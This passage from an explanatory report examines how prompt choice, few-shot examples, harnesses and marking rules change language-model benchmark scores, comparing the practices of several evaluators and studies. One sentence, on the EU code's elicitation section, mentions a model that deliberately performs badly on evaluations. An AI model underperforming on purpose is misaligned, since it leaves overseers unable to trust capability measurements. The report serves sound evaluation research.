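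The gain can also be large only because extra training barely helps on a benchmark. If $p(C)$ is nearly flat, even a small improvement corresponds to a large increase in compute. A technique's inventors may also report the benchmarks on which it looks best. For chain of thought, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 9 on some tasks by comparing two sizes of Google's PaLM model. Google had trained the larger one on too little text for its size, so the comparison overstated the technique's benefit, and newer models gave smaller gains.

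For today's models, "five to twenty times" is best taken as a sign that techniques applied after training have mattered a great deal, not as a correction to apply to a score. Davidson and colleagues warn that a technique's gain can change with model size, and they avoid extrapolating to larger models. Their survey covers models from 2023 and earlier. It also counts instruction tuning as an enhancement, but developers now build both instruction tuning and long reasoning into their models. An evaluator who adds "Let's think step by step" to a reasoning model's prompt is therefore unlikely to get the gain that researchers measured on PaLM.

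The range is also a poor guide to hand-crafted prompts, because the survey includes fine-tuning on new data and teaching a model to use a web browser. It can't easily be extended to agents either, because if no model can do a task without a harness, no amount of training compute will raise $p(C')$ to the score achieved with one.

Regardless of the exact figures, Davidson and colleagues recommend that evaluators use the best available techniques when testing for dangerous capabilities, treat the results as lower bounds and leave a safety buffer. In 2023, for example, Anthropic counted a task as passed even if its model succeeded just 10% of the time.

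### Labour, transfer and unequal effort

Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the compute of the original training, but they did not estimate the cost of labour, which can be much higher than the cost of compute. The technique for checking mathematical steps used about 0.001% of the original compute, but people had to label 800,000 steps. At five seconds per label, that would take more than 1,100 hours.

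METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete its 2024 elicitation procedure within a month, and designed the full evaluation around a budget of a few million dollars. A time-horizon evaluation now takes at least one to two weeks. METR says it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited.

Evaluators have to redo much of this work for the next model. UK AISI says current methods often transfer poorly across models and tasks, and METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with the ReAct harness and GPT-5 with Triframe. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools such as web search. A harness that split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater beat ReAct for the Claude models on the harder questions, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5.

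The choice of harness also mattered more on harder questions. After Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, it changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points on the harder questions and 3 points on the easier ones. The ReAct harness had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the difference.

Unequal effort is hard to avoid because elicitation transfers poorly between models and evaluators rarely have time to tune every model equally. Starace notes that for its original time-horizon paper, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models and did lighter elicitation for the others. That is reasonable for finding out what the two most important models can do, but less so for comparing them with the rest.

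### Choosing the best prompt

Trying many prompts also introduces a statistical error, even if the evaluator treats every model alike. Suppose a model would answer 60% of all possible questions of some kind correctly, and a test contains 200 of them. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true 60%, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

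or about 3.5 points. Now suppose the evaluator tries ten prompts that are all equally good. Some will score above 60% by luck and some below, and the evaluator keeps the highest. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of ten lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the truth. The expected score of the "best" prompt is therefore about 65.3%, although it is no better than the other nine.

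The errors are correlated in practice because all ten prompts are tested on the same 200 questions. If the test has unusually easy questions, all ten prompts tend to score higher, which doesn't help one prompt beat another. When every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the expected excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The table gives the excess in points for this test.

| Prompts tried | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
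|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of prompts. An evaluator who tries fifty prompts on one model and two on another gives the first an advantage of several points, even if both models are equally capable.

Scoring the chosen prompt on a separate test set removes this bias. Prompt $j$ scores $q_j + \varepsilon_j$ on the development set, where $q_j$ is its true accuracy and $\varepsilon_j$ is luck. Choosing the highest score favours prompts with a large $\varepsilon_j$, so the winner's luck is positive on average. On new questions, the same prompt scores $q_j + \eta_j$, where the new luck $\eta_j$ averages zero because it did not affect the choice. In the example, the winning prompt's expected score falls back to 60%. If one prompt really is better, its higher $q_j$ also raises its expected test score.

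The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists tuning on the questions used for the final score among "the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends setting aside two to five items for informal exploration, then using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. Evaluators should also record every change, the reason for it and its effect.

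On a small benchmark, this split makes the score much less precise. If the evaluator keeps 50 of the 200 questions for the final test, the standard error doubles to about 6.9 points. The score is no longer biased, but its typical random error is larger than the bias that the split removed. The Network acknowledges that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of items matters more. With several thousand questions, an evaluator could tune on a few hundred and keep the rest for the test.

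METR's rules allow evaluators to repair spurious failures after seeing the test runs, so tuning and testing are not completely separate. These repairs tend to raise the score because they mostly turn failures into successes. METR accepts this to avoid missing a dangerous ability, but it makes the results less suitable for ranking models. A test set protects against selection bias only while the evaluator does not use it to choose. An evaluator who rewrites the prompt after a disappointing test score and tests again on the same questions reintroduces that bias, because the better score may be partly luck.

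## How does practice differ between evaluators?

Few organisations that publish capability scores search for good prompts as thoroughly as METR's guidelines recommend. Some test hundreds of models, too many to tune a prompt for each. Others choose a plain prompt because they want to rank models or predict what ordinary users will see.

### Open-source test suites

Researchers at Stanford University built HELM to run many models on the same tests. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reports that developers had been choosing their own benchmarks, so the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core tests. The Stanford team ran 30 models themselves and raised the figure to 96.0%. Their prompts normally contained five worked examples, the same for every model, and they published both the prompts and the models' answers.

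The EleutherAI evaluation harness, from a non-profit research group, is a toolkit for running many benchmarks. A file for each task sets the prompt and the scoring rule, but users can change the number of examples in the prompt. Two laboratories that report using this harness may therefore have given their models different prompts.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *OLMES*, which covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They picked five examples for each benchmark by hand and fixed them for everyone. The evaluator then tests each model in two formats. In one, the model chooses a letter. In the other, the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to the text of each answer. The higher score counts, because weaker base models often cannot handle the letter format:

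$$\max\{\, s(M, e_{\text{letter}}),\; s(M, e_{\text{text}}) \,\}$$

Searching over just two prompt formats narrows the elicitation gap for models that one format suits badly, and it gives the evaluator no chance to work harder on a favoured model.

Evaluators can use the same number of examples and still differ in the rest of their procedure. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, compared three versions of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. All three used five examples, but they differed in how they determined the model's answer and slightly in the wording of the prompt.

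| Version of MMLU | What counted as the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | The most probable of the four letters | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM | Whatever the model would write next | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| EleutherAI harness at the time | The most probable combination of letter and answer text | 48.8% | 52.7% |

LLaMA led by about seven points in the first two versions and trailed by four in the third. EleutherAI later changed its version. The International Network now advises evaluators to always score different models' outputs by the same rule, even when they have good reason to vary the prompts.

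### Independent trackers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, runs many benchmarks itself. On question-and-answer tests, it generally gives models a plain instruction and no examples. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it lets models write and run Python code. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models on quality, speed and price, also gives instructions without examples, because it considers this suitable for instruction-tuned models.

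Both organisations compare many models, as HELM did, but they leave out the few-shot examples that HELM included. The models had changed since HELM's first round, when many were base models, which needed examples to give them a pattern to continue.

### OpenAI's case against few-shot prompts

OpenAI argued for dropping worked examples in *simple evals*, a small code library it released to show outsiders how it measured the accuracy of its new models. It notes that scores are sensitive to prompting and that prompts vary widely across published work. Some researchers use few-shot prompts, and others give the model a role, as in "You are an expert software programmer". OpenAI calls these approaches "carryovers from evaluating base models" and from models that were worse at following instructions. It prefers zero-shot chain of thought with a simple instruction such as "Solve the following multiple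 choice problem", which it believes better reflects how the models perform in realistic use.

Examples were indeed once used to get usable answers from base models, but they may still raise scores. OpenAI offers no comparison of the two kinds of prompt in the library, so settling the question requires experiments on current models.

The appeal to realistic use is also questionable. People seldom type solved examples into a chatbot, but many use models that can search the web or run code. OpenAI's figures for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini come from runs without tools, so they may understate what those users would get on some tasks.

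OpenAI did not follow its own preference on DROP, a reading comprehension test that requires some arithmetic, where its results table gives three-shot scores. For the same table, OpenAI tested models from o1 onwards on a newer 500-question version of the MATH benchmark and older models on the original. For other developers' models, it listed reported scores and entered the prompt as "unknown".

Users of reasoning models can often choose how much the model reasons before it answers, a setting that did not exist when researchers devised few-shot testing. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, o3-mini scored 67.6% at low effort, 74.9% at medium and 77.2% at high. Two evaluators using different effort levels could both truthfully report a zero-shot score for the same model and differ by nearly ten points.

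OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it would stop adding new models and results to the library, though it would keep hosting the reference code for three benchmarks (HealthBench, BrowseComp and SimpleQA). The notice was still in place in May 2026. The library is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI thought about prompts up to mid-2025, but weaker evidence of how it tests its models now.

For newer models, the main source is the system card, which a developer publishes alongside a release. In *PREP-Eval* (2026), Carro, Burnell and colleagues criticise recent cards from the largest developers, citing those for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all from 2025. They found very little information about why the developers had chosen the benchmarks they reported, or whether the developers had run others without reporting them. The usual justification was a benchmark's popularity.

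### Public bodies

UK AISI has used few-shot prompts and hand-crafted elicitation together. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes how its staff tested models on open-ended questions before the institute took its present name in February 2025. They took worked examples from one set of questions, tried out prompts and settings on a second, and measured the result on a third. They did this separately for each model because some models responded particularly well to few-shot prompts and others were more sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

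The aim was to estimate the most that highly skilled users could get out of a model. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen write that ideally the staff would have repeated the elicitation for each kind of user, with only the tools that user would realistically have. In practice the staff did it once, with as many promising techniques as they could, which the two writers call a compromise. The result helps to judge what an expert could do with a model, but it doesn't show how much less a beginner would get.

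The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models and writes guidance for other evaluators. In 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. In 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 and concluded that it trails the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

The table compares these practices. The entries for HELM and UK AISI are based on the documents discussed above, and both organisations may have changed how they work since then.

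| Who | Purpose | Examples in the prompt | Tools and tuning | What is disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | Compare many models under the same conditions | Usually five, the same for every model | No tuning for individual models | Prompts and full answers |
| EleutherAI harness | Give researchers shared, repeatable tests | Set for each task, but the user can change the number | Up to the user | Code and task files; the user must report any changes |
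| OLMES | Make scores from different papers comparable | Five, chosen by hand and fixed | Best of two answer formats | Prompts, examples and code |
| Epoch AI | Follow progress over time | Generally none | Python on FrontierMath | Methods, and logs of many runs |
| Artificial Analysis | Rank models for buyers and developers | None | Standard instructions for all models | Methods and prompts |
| OpenAI, *simple evals* | Explain published scores and reflect realistic use | None, except three on DROP | No tools for o3 and o4-mini | Code, system message and reasoning effort |
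| Developers' system cards (2025) | Describe a new model and its risks | Varies by benchmark | Varies by benchmark | Little on why the developer chose the benchmarks |
| UK AISI, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe it | Estimate what highly skilled users could achieve | Few-shot prompts, among other techniques | Tuned for each model on separate questions | Method and marking template, without its examples |
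| CAISI | Compare models and guide other evaluators | Depends on the purpose of the test | Depends on the purpose of the test | Reports on some models, and draft guidance |

### What official texts ask for

The strictest wording is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. The safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and, as Carro and colleagues note, requires signatories to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations of the relevant risks. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 also requires them to show that these evaluations are reproducible and that the results are valid both within the test and beyond it.

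The same appendix has a section on elicitation, which requires signatories to keep the risk of under-elicitation low and to guard against a model that deliberately performs badly. The methods it mentions include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, better scaffolding and more computing power while the model is answering. At a minimum, evaluators must be as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being studied. They must also give the model the kind of scaffolding and tools it is likely to have in use.

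A fixed few-shot prompt would rarely meet this standard, though the standard is lower when the attackers in the scenario are less skilled. Compliance is hard to check because nobody knows exactly how skilled those attackers are, and the signatory makes the first estimate.

In the United States, the guidance is voluntary and less specific. NIST released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The International Network was still linking to that first draft in July. According to the Network, the draft calls elicitation "performance optimisation". The Network also draws on it for three principles of test design: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control.

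These principles can conflict. A single prompt makes models easy to compare and costs little, but it may be nothing like the way people use any of them. Neither NIST's announcement nor the Network's guidance ranks the three. Besides the log of changes that the Network wants from anyone who tunes a prompt, it asks evaluators to write down:

- the settings they discarded and why they chose the final ones
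- the reasoning effort, the sampling settings and the number of attempts at each question
- the company whose servers ran the model, because some providers run a degraded version
- whether the model's safeguards were on, and any attempts to get round them

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) also says evaluators should report a test's purpose, its protocol and the model's configuration, but withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. UK AISI did this when it removed the two worked examples from its automatic marker's prompt before publishing it. That was sensible if the examples came from questions about dangerous subjects, but it means outsiders can't rebuild the marker exactly.

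### PREP-Eval

Carro and colleagues want evaluators to commit to a plan before they see any results. Their protocol borrows pre-registration from medicine and psychology, where researchers file a plan in a time-stamped archive before collecting data. Readers can then tell which analyses the researchers planned and which they added later.

Before testing, the evaluator writes a plan that states the purpose of the evaluation, the question it should answer and what would count as success. The plan also gives the model's name and version, whether it is a base or fine-tuned model (if known), the reasons for choosing the benchmark and the method for analysing the results. During the test, the evaluator records the configuration and any errors. The final report includes the prompts in an appendix and explains every departure from the plan.

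Registering benchmarks and prompts in advance would help with several of the problems above. A developer that had registered ten benchmarks could not quietly report only the best six, and an evaluator who had registered a five-shot prompt would have to explain any change.

The protocol is less useful for judging how hard someone searched for a good prompt. Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to document changes they make after a pilot, but none of their checklists includes the number of prompts tried or the hours spent on each model. An evaluator could follow the protocol and still leave readers unable to tell whether every model had equal help. The Network's list of discarded settings comes closer to providing this information.

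Elicitation is also hard to pre-register, because evaluators can't know in advance which failures they will find. Carro and colleagues say their protocol suits neither purely exploratory work nor evaluations on very short timelines. An evaluator could still register limits on the search, for example by committing to try at most forty prompts per model, use only the development set, and fix the final prompt before anyone runs the test set. The protocol has had little testing. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with six cases, but five are existing studies they rewrote to fit it and the sixth is hypothetical.

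Collecting results in one place may expose differences sooner. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a project that converts results from HELM, the EleutherAI harness and UK AISI's Inspect software into a common format. The project has results for nearly 5,800 models on 633 benchmarks. Readers can then see when two scores for the same model disagree, though finding the reason still depends on what each evaluator recorded.

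### The Gemini launch

When Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023, it compared scores obtained with different prompting procedures. It announced that its largest model, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts, whose estimated score was 89.8%. Beside that score, it listed GPT-4's 86.4%. Google noted in small print that GPT-4's score came from a prompt with five worked examples and Gemini's from a method labelled "CoT@32".

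Google's technical report explains the method. The model writes 32 chains of thought for each question, each ending in an answer. Let $v$ be the share of the 32 that agree on the most common answer $\hat{y}$, and let $y_0$ be the answer the model gives without a chain of thought. The final answer is

$$y = \begin{cases} \hat{y} & \text{if } v \geq \tau \\ y_0 & \text{if } v < \tau \end{cases}$$

The method uses the majority answer only when the majority reaches a threshold $\tau$, which Google chose separately for each model using a validation set. This is tuned elicitation, and Google was right to tune on questions separate from the test questions.

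The report also gives scores for both models under matching procedures.

| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| One answer, no chain of thought | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 |
| Majority of 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | 87.3% | −2.3 |
| Majority of 32, with the threshold | 90.0% | 87.3% | +2.7 |
| As shown at the launch | 90.0% (threshold) | 86.4% (five examples) | +3.6 |

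How much the mismatch mattered depends on which procedure one takes as the standard. Write $G$ for Gemini Ultra, $P$ for GPT-4, $e_5$ for the five examples and $e_{32}$ for the threshold method. The lead shown at the launch splits in two ways:

$$s(G,e_{32}) - s(P,e_5) = \underbrace{[s(G,e_{32}) - s(P,e_{32})]}_{2.7} + \underbrace{[s(P,e_{32}) - s(P,e_5)]}_{0.9}$$

$$s(G,e_{32}) - s(P,e_5) = \underbrace{[s(G,e_5) - s(P,e_5)]}_{-2.7} + \underbrace{[s(G,e_{32}) - s(G,e_5)]}_{6.3}$$

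Gemini's lead would have been 0.9 points smaller if both models had used the threshold method, and Gemini would have trailed if both had used five examples.

Matching the procedures doesn't settle which model was better at MMLU. The threshold added five points to Gemini's majority vote and nothing to GPT-4's, but the scores can't show why. Gemini may have had more knowledge that the other methods failed to bring out. Or Google's researchers, who devised the method while working on Gemini, may have found one that happened to suit their model, and a comparable effort on GPT-4 might have produced one that suited GPT-4.

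Google disclosed both procedures in its technical report, so readers could make the comparison. People tend to drop the labels when they copy scores. OpenAI's table lists Gemini Ultra at 83.7% on MMLU, the five-example figure, but marks the prompt "unknown". The same column lists the May 2024 version of GPT-4o at 87.2%, obtained by OpenAI's zero-shot method. This time the difference in procedure probably works against Gemini.

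### How much purpose explains

Much of the variation in practice makes sense once one knows what each evaluator wants to find out. Someone ranking models wants the difference $s(M_1, e_0) - s(M_2, e_0)$ under one prompt $e_0$, so a fixed prompt is the natural choice. Someone forecasting ordinary use wants an average over the ways people really ask. If $U$ is the distribution of those ways, the target is

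$$\mathbb{E}_{e \sim U}[\, s(M, e)\,]$$

UK AISI's tuning and OpenAI's simple instructions both follow from what each organisation was trying to measure. A plain zero-shot prompt is a reasonable stand-in for typical use when most users write plain requests. An evaluator trying to put a limit on risk needs the model's best performance across all reasonable prompts, and has to search for it.

HELM and Artificial Analysis both exist to compare models, but HELM's prompts contained five examples and those of Artificial Analysis contain none. The kind of model being tested explains this difference better than the evaluator's purpose does. Purpose also doesn't explain the three-way disagreement over LLaMA's MMLU score, which arose because programmers made different choices about a detail that most readers never see.

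UK AISI tuned its prompts to find an upper limit, but then averaged the marks of typically five answers to each question, so its method only partly fit that purpose. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, its average mark is 0.4, but the chance that at least one of five independent answers is correct is $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. The second figure is the relevant one for a user who can recognise a correct answer. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen acknowledge that the best of several answers may be more informative for some risks, but warn that picking the highest mark can also reward wrong answers that the automatic marker scored too highly.

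Because their time was limited, UK AISI's staff put more effort into eliciting models that came from an unfamiliar family or looked likely to set a new record, so the models in a comparison may not have received equal attention. The conclusion that Kimi K3 trails its American rivals rests on such a comparison, so it depends on how evenly the two institutes elicited the models as well as how thoroughly they tested each one.

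Developers also have a commercial interest in the result. Carro and colleagues point out that a company can choose the benchmarks, rivals and metrics that favor its model. On tests of dangerous capabilities, developers have the opposite incentive, because a low score makes a model easier to release. A developer could therefore have reason to tune its prompts carefully for the benchmarks in its announcement and stop tuning early for those in its safety case. Readers could check for this if system cards reported the effort spent on each set of benchmarks.

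## How much do the chosen examples change the score, and do they still help current models?

An evaluator who gives every model the same five examples still has to choose the examples, their order and their format. With models from 2020 and 2021, these choices could move a score from chance to nearly the best result then known. Newer models' scores usually vary less, though large differences still occur, and some models now do worse with examples than without them.

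### Bias towards certain labels

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (*Calibrate Before Use*, 2021) tested GPT-3 on SST-2, in which the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four examples and ran each set in every possible order. With the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, reordering the examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

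In one study, a language model favoured labels that appeared often in the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. When three positive examples came before a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of the test sentences negative, so the last example outweighed the other three. On a set of factual questions, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although one of those four was correct for only 24.7% of the questions. When sorting text into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

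A biased model may still be able to tell the classes apart. One prompt biased GPT-3 heavily towards "positive", so it mislabelled many negative sentences. If the threshold for calling a sentence positive had been a probability of 68%, instead of the usual 50%, its accuracy would have been 94%.

Zhao and colleagues correct for the bias without any extra labelled data. They keep the prompt and its examples, but replace the test sentence with something empty of content, such as "N/A". Ideally the model would then give both labels 50%. With one pair of examples it gave "positive" 61.8%. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of label $y$ for a real test sentence and $p_0(y)$ its probability for the empty one. The corrected answer is

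$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

Suppose the model gives a sentence a 55% chance of being positive. Dividing gives $0.55/0.618 \approx 0.89$ for positive and $0.45/0.382 \approx 1.18$ for negative, so the answer changes to negative. This raises the threshold for a positive answer from 50% to 61.8%.

The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and made accuracy vary less from prompt to prompt. It requires access to the model's probabilities and doesn't help a model that can't do the task. For longer answers, Zhao and colleagues applied it only to the first token.

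### The order of the examples

An order of examples that works well for one model may work poorly for another. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four SST-2 examples on models ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to the full GPT-3. With one order, the largest GPT-2 had an accuracy of 88.7% and the next largest had 51.6%. The rankings of the orders by score were almost unrelated between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.05.

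On some tasks, scores varied less with larger models. For the full GPT-3, the standard deviation across runs was only 0.6 points on SST-2 but 7.3 points on Subj, a task of separating subjective sentences from objective ones. These figures are rough because cost limited Lu and colleagues to two sets of examples with that model.

Bad orders usually made a model give one label far too often. Lu and colleagues used this to find better orders without labelling more data. They had the model write new sentences, ran every order on those sentences, and looked at the share $p_m(v)$ that received label $v$ under order $m$. They then preferred orders with a high entropy,

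$$E_m = -\sum_v p_m(v) \log p_m(v)$$

which is largest when the model uses all the labels equally often. For the largest GPT-2 on SST-2, this raised average accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8%. The method suits tests with equally common labels. If 90% of the test sentences were negative, it would favour the wrong orders. They also tried the "N/A" correction and found that it raised accuracy but left a lot of variation between orders.

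These results weaken the argument that giving every model the same few-shot prompt treats them equally. If an evaluator picks an example order that works well on one model and uses it for all of them, that order is effectively random for the others.

### Layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only the layout. They varied capitalization, spacing, the separators between fields, and whether options were labeled with letters or numerals. All the layouts were plausible choices and meant the same thing.

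The spread is the score under the best prompt layout minus the score under the worst. With ten random layouts for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate the spread.

Some of the spread in scores between layouts is luck, as is some of the gain from keeping the best of several prompts. If ten layouts were equally good and a model answered 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, the highest and lowest scores would differ by about 4.5 points on average, or 3.2 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5 between layouts. Luck could explain a good part of a typical spread, but nowhere near 76 points. But ten layouts are a small sample, and a wider search might find better and worse ones.

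Layout also affected which model scored higher. Sclar and colleagues compared the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. When one version led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant.

They recommend reporting a range of scores over several layouts. Their program, FormatSpread, does this without testing every layout in full. It uses half its budget to search for the best layout and half for the worst, and tests the most promising layouts in each search on more questions. With GPT-3.5, searching 320 layouts cost less than $10 per task on average, and the median spread was 6.4 points.

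### When is a few-shot score truly few-shot?

Researchers may use hundreds of other examples to design a prompt that contains only five. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) calls this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, researchers choose the prompt using only the examples it contains. The paper classes the original GPT-3 tests as tuned because the GPT-3 researchers had used validation data to try different phrasings and numbers of examples.

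To see how much tuning contributed, Perez and colleagues tried to choose prompts fairly. They tested nine models, up to the full GPT-3, on 41 kinds of factual question with about 12 candidate prompts for each. One of their methods was cross-validation. They hid one of the five examples, gave the model the other four, and recorded the probability it assigned to the hidden answer. After doing this for each example in turn, they chose the prompt $e$ with the lowest value of

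$$\mathrm{CV}(e) = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \log p(y_k \mid x_k,\ \text{the other four examples},\ e)$$

Averaging over all 120 orders of the examples kept a lucky order from deciding which prompt was chosen. Even so, the chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. With the full GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, against 9% for picking at random. With smaller models, its choice had only about a 56% chance of beating an average prompt.

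Perez and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated how well language models learn from a few examples. They argue that a prompt tuned on a large validation set should be compared with a model trained on the same total amount of data, because a researcher could have trained a model on that validation set instead.

This is a strong objection to claims about learning from little data. It matters much less for claims about capability, because one prompt that works on fresh questions is enough to show a capability, however long it took to find. But someone who reports that a model "learned the task from five examples" should mention it if they used 500 others to choose the prompt.

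### Are newer models still sensitive?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured the effects of example order and selection separately on 15 models. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples and ran each set in ten orders. The score varied only slightly more when they changed the examples (a standard deviation of 2.3 points) than when they changed the order (2.0 points).

A standard deviation of two points is far less than the swing from 54% to 93% in the early GPT-3 tests, but the comparison isn't exact because the older figure is the difference between two extreme orders, while a standard deviation describes typical variation. Li and colleagues also used at least eight examples per prompt and balanced them across the labels.

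Within most families, larger models' scores varied somewhat less, but size did not reliably predict how much a score would vary. Gemma-3 with 27 billion weights varied by 1.6 points with the order of the examples and 2.6 with their selection. GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, varied by 2.3 and 2.0. It was the only GPT-5 model tested, so the results provide little evidence about the largest models of its generation.

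They also looked for the best order on a development set. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order chosen using the test answers. The search needed about 250 labelled questions, so it counts as what Perez and colleagues call tuned few-shot learning. The orders did not carry over to other tests, since the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than an average order on another.

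An evaluator can handle variation of this size by averaging. If a random set of examples in a random order typically shifts a score by two to three points, averaging over nine such draws reduces the typical error to a point or less.

Odd formatting can still lower scores much more. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates one example from the next, trying 30 characters such as commas, hashes and exclamation marks. On MMLU, the difference between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. They could make any of the models rank first by choosing the character. A Llama model with 70 billion weights was no more robust than the smaller one.

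GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, scored between 78.6% when "@" separated the examples and 33.0% when a question mark did. The question mark accounts for much of that 45.6-point spread. Across all 30 characters, GPT-4o averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, which would fall to about 5.7 without the question mark. Few evaluators would put a question mark between examples. Su and colleagues found that a line break, which many evaluators already use, works well. Telling the model which character separates the examples also helped, raising Qwen's score by 14.2 points.

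### Is the model sensitive, or the marking?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how evaluators mark the answers. They ran seven models with 12 differently worded prompts for each benchmark and marked the answers in two ways. The first used rigid rules, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options. The second used another language model as a judge, which was given the question and checked whether the model's response meant the same thing as the correct answer.

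On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the rigid rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Hua and colleagues also report a 17-point range with the judge, but that can't be right, because 12 scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.

The judge also made rankings more stable. For the four open models, the table shows the average correlation between rankings from different prompts, where 1 means every prompt gave the same ranking.

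| Benchmark | Rigid rules | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On GPQA, the hardest of the three, the rankings still changed a good deal from prompt to prompt. When people marked a sample of Gemma-2's GPQA answers, the answers to a question were all right or all wrong across the 12 prompts for only 52% of the questions. The overall score can still stay steady if about as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. But these changes suggest that the wording can affect what the model answers, as well as how the answer looks.

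A better answer-matching rule can remove the problem without a judge. On the MATH benchmark, Hua and colleagues used software that recognises equivalent expressions, so one half and 0.5 count as the same answer. Rankings were then about as stable with this rule (0.959) as with the judge (0.965).

Marking may also explain part of the effect of the separating character. But Su and colleagues have some evidence of a deeper cause. On a dictionary lookup task, good separators increased the model's attention to the words it needed. Hua and colleagues changed the wording of the prompts but not the choice or order of examples, so their results don't show that a judge would also remove the effects of choice and order.

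Researchers still consider prompt sensitivity a problem. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (October 2026) calls it well documented and notes that instruction-tuned models still do worse with valid but unseen phrasings. The size of the problem in the strongest current models is less certain, because the 45.5-point gap the paper quotes between a model's best and worst prompts comes from a Llama 2 model from 2023.

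### How many examples help?

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five instruction-tuned models to sort 200 news articles into four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology), giving them between zero and eight examples. The table gives each model's F1 score, averaged over the four topics. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of articles the model assigned to a topic that belong there with the share of that topic's articles that the model found.

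| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

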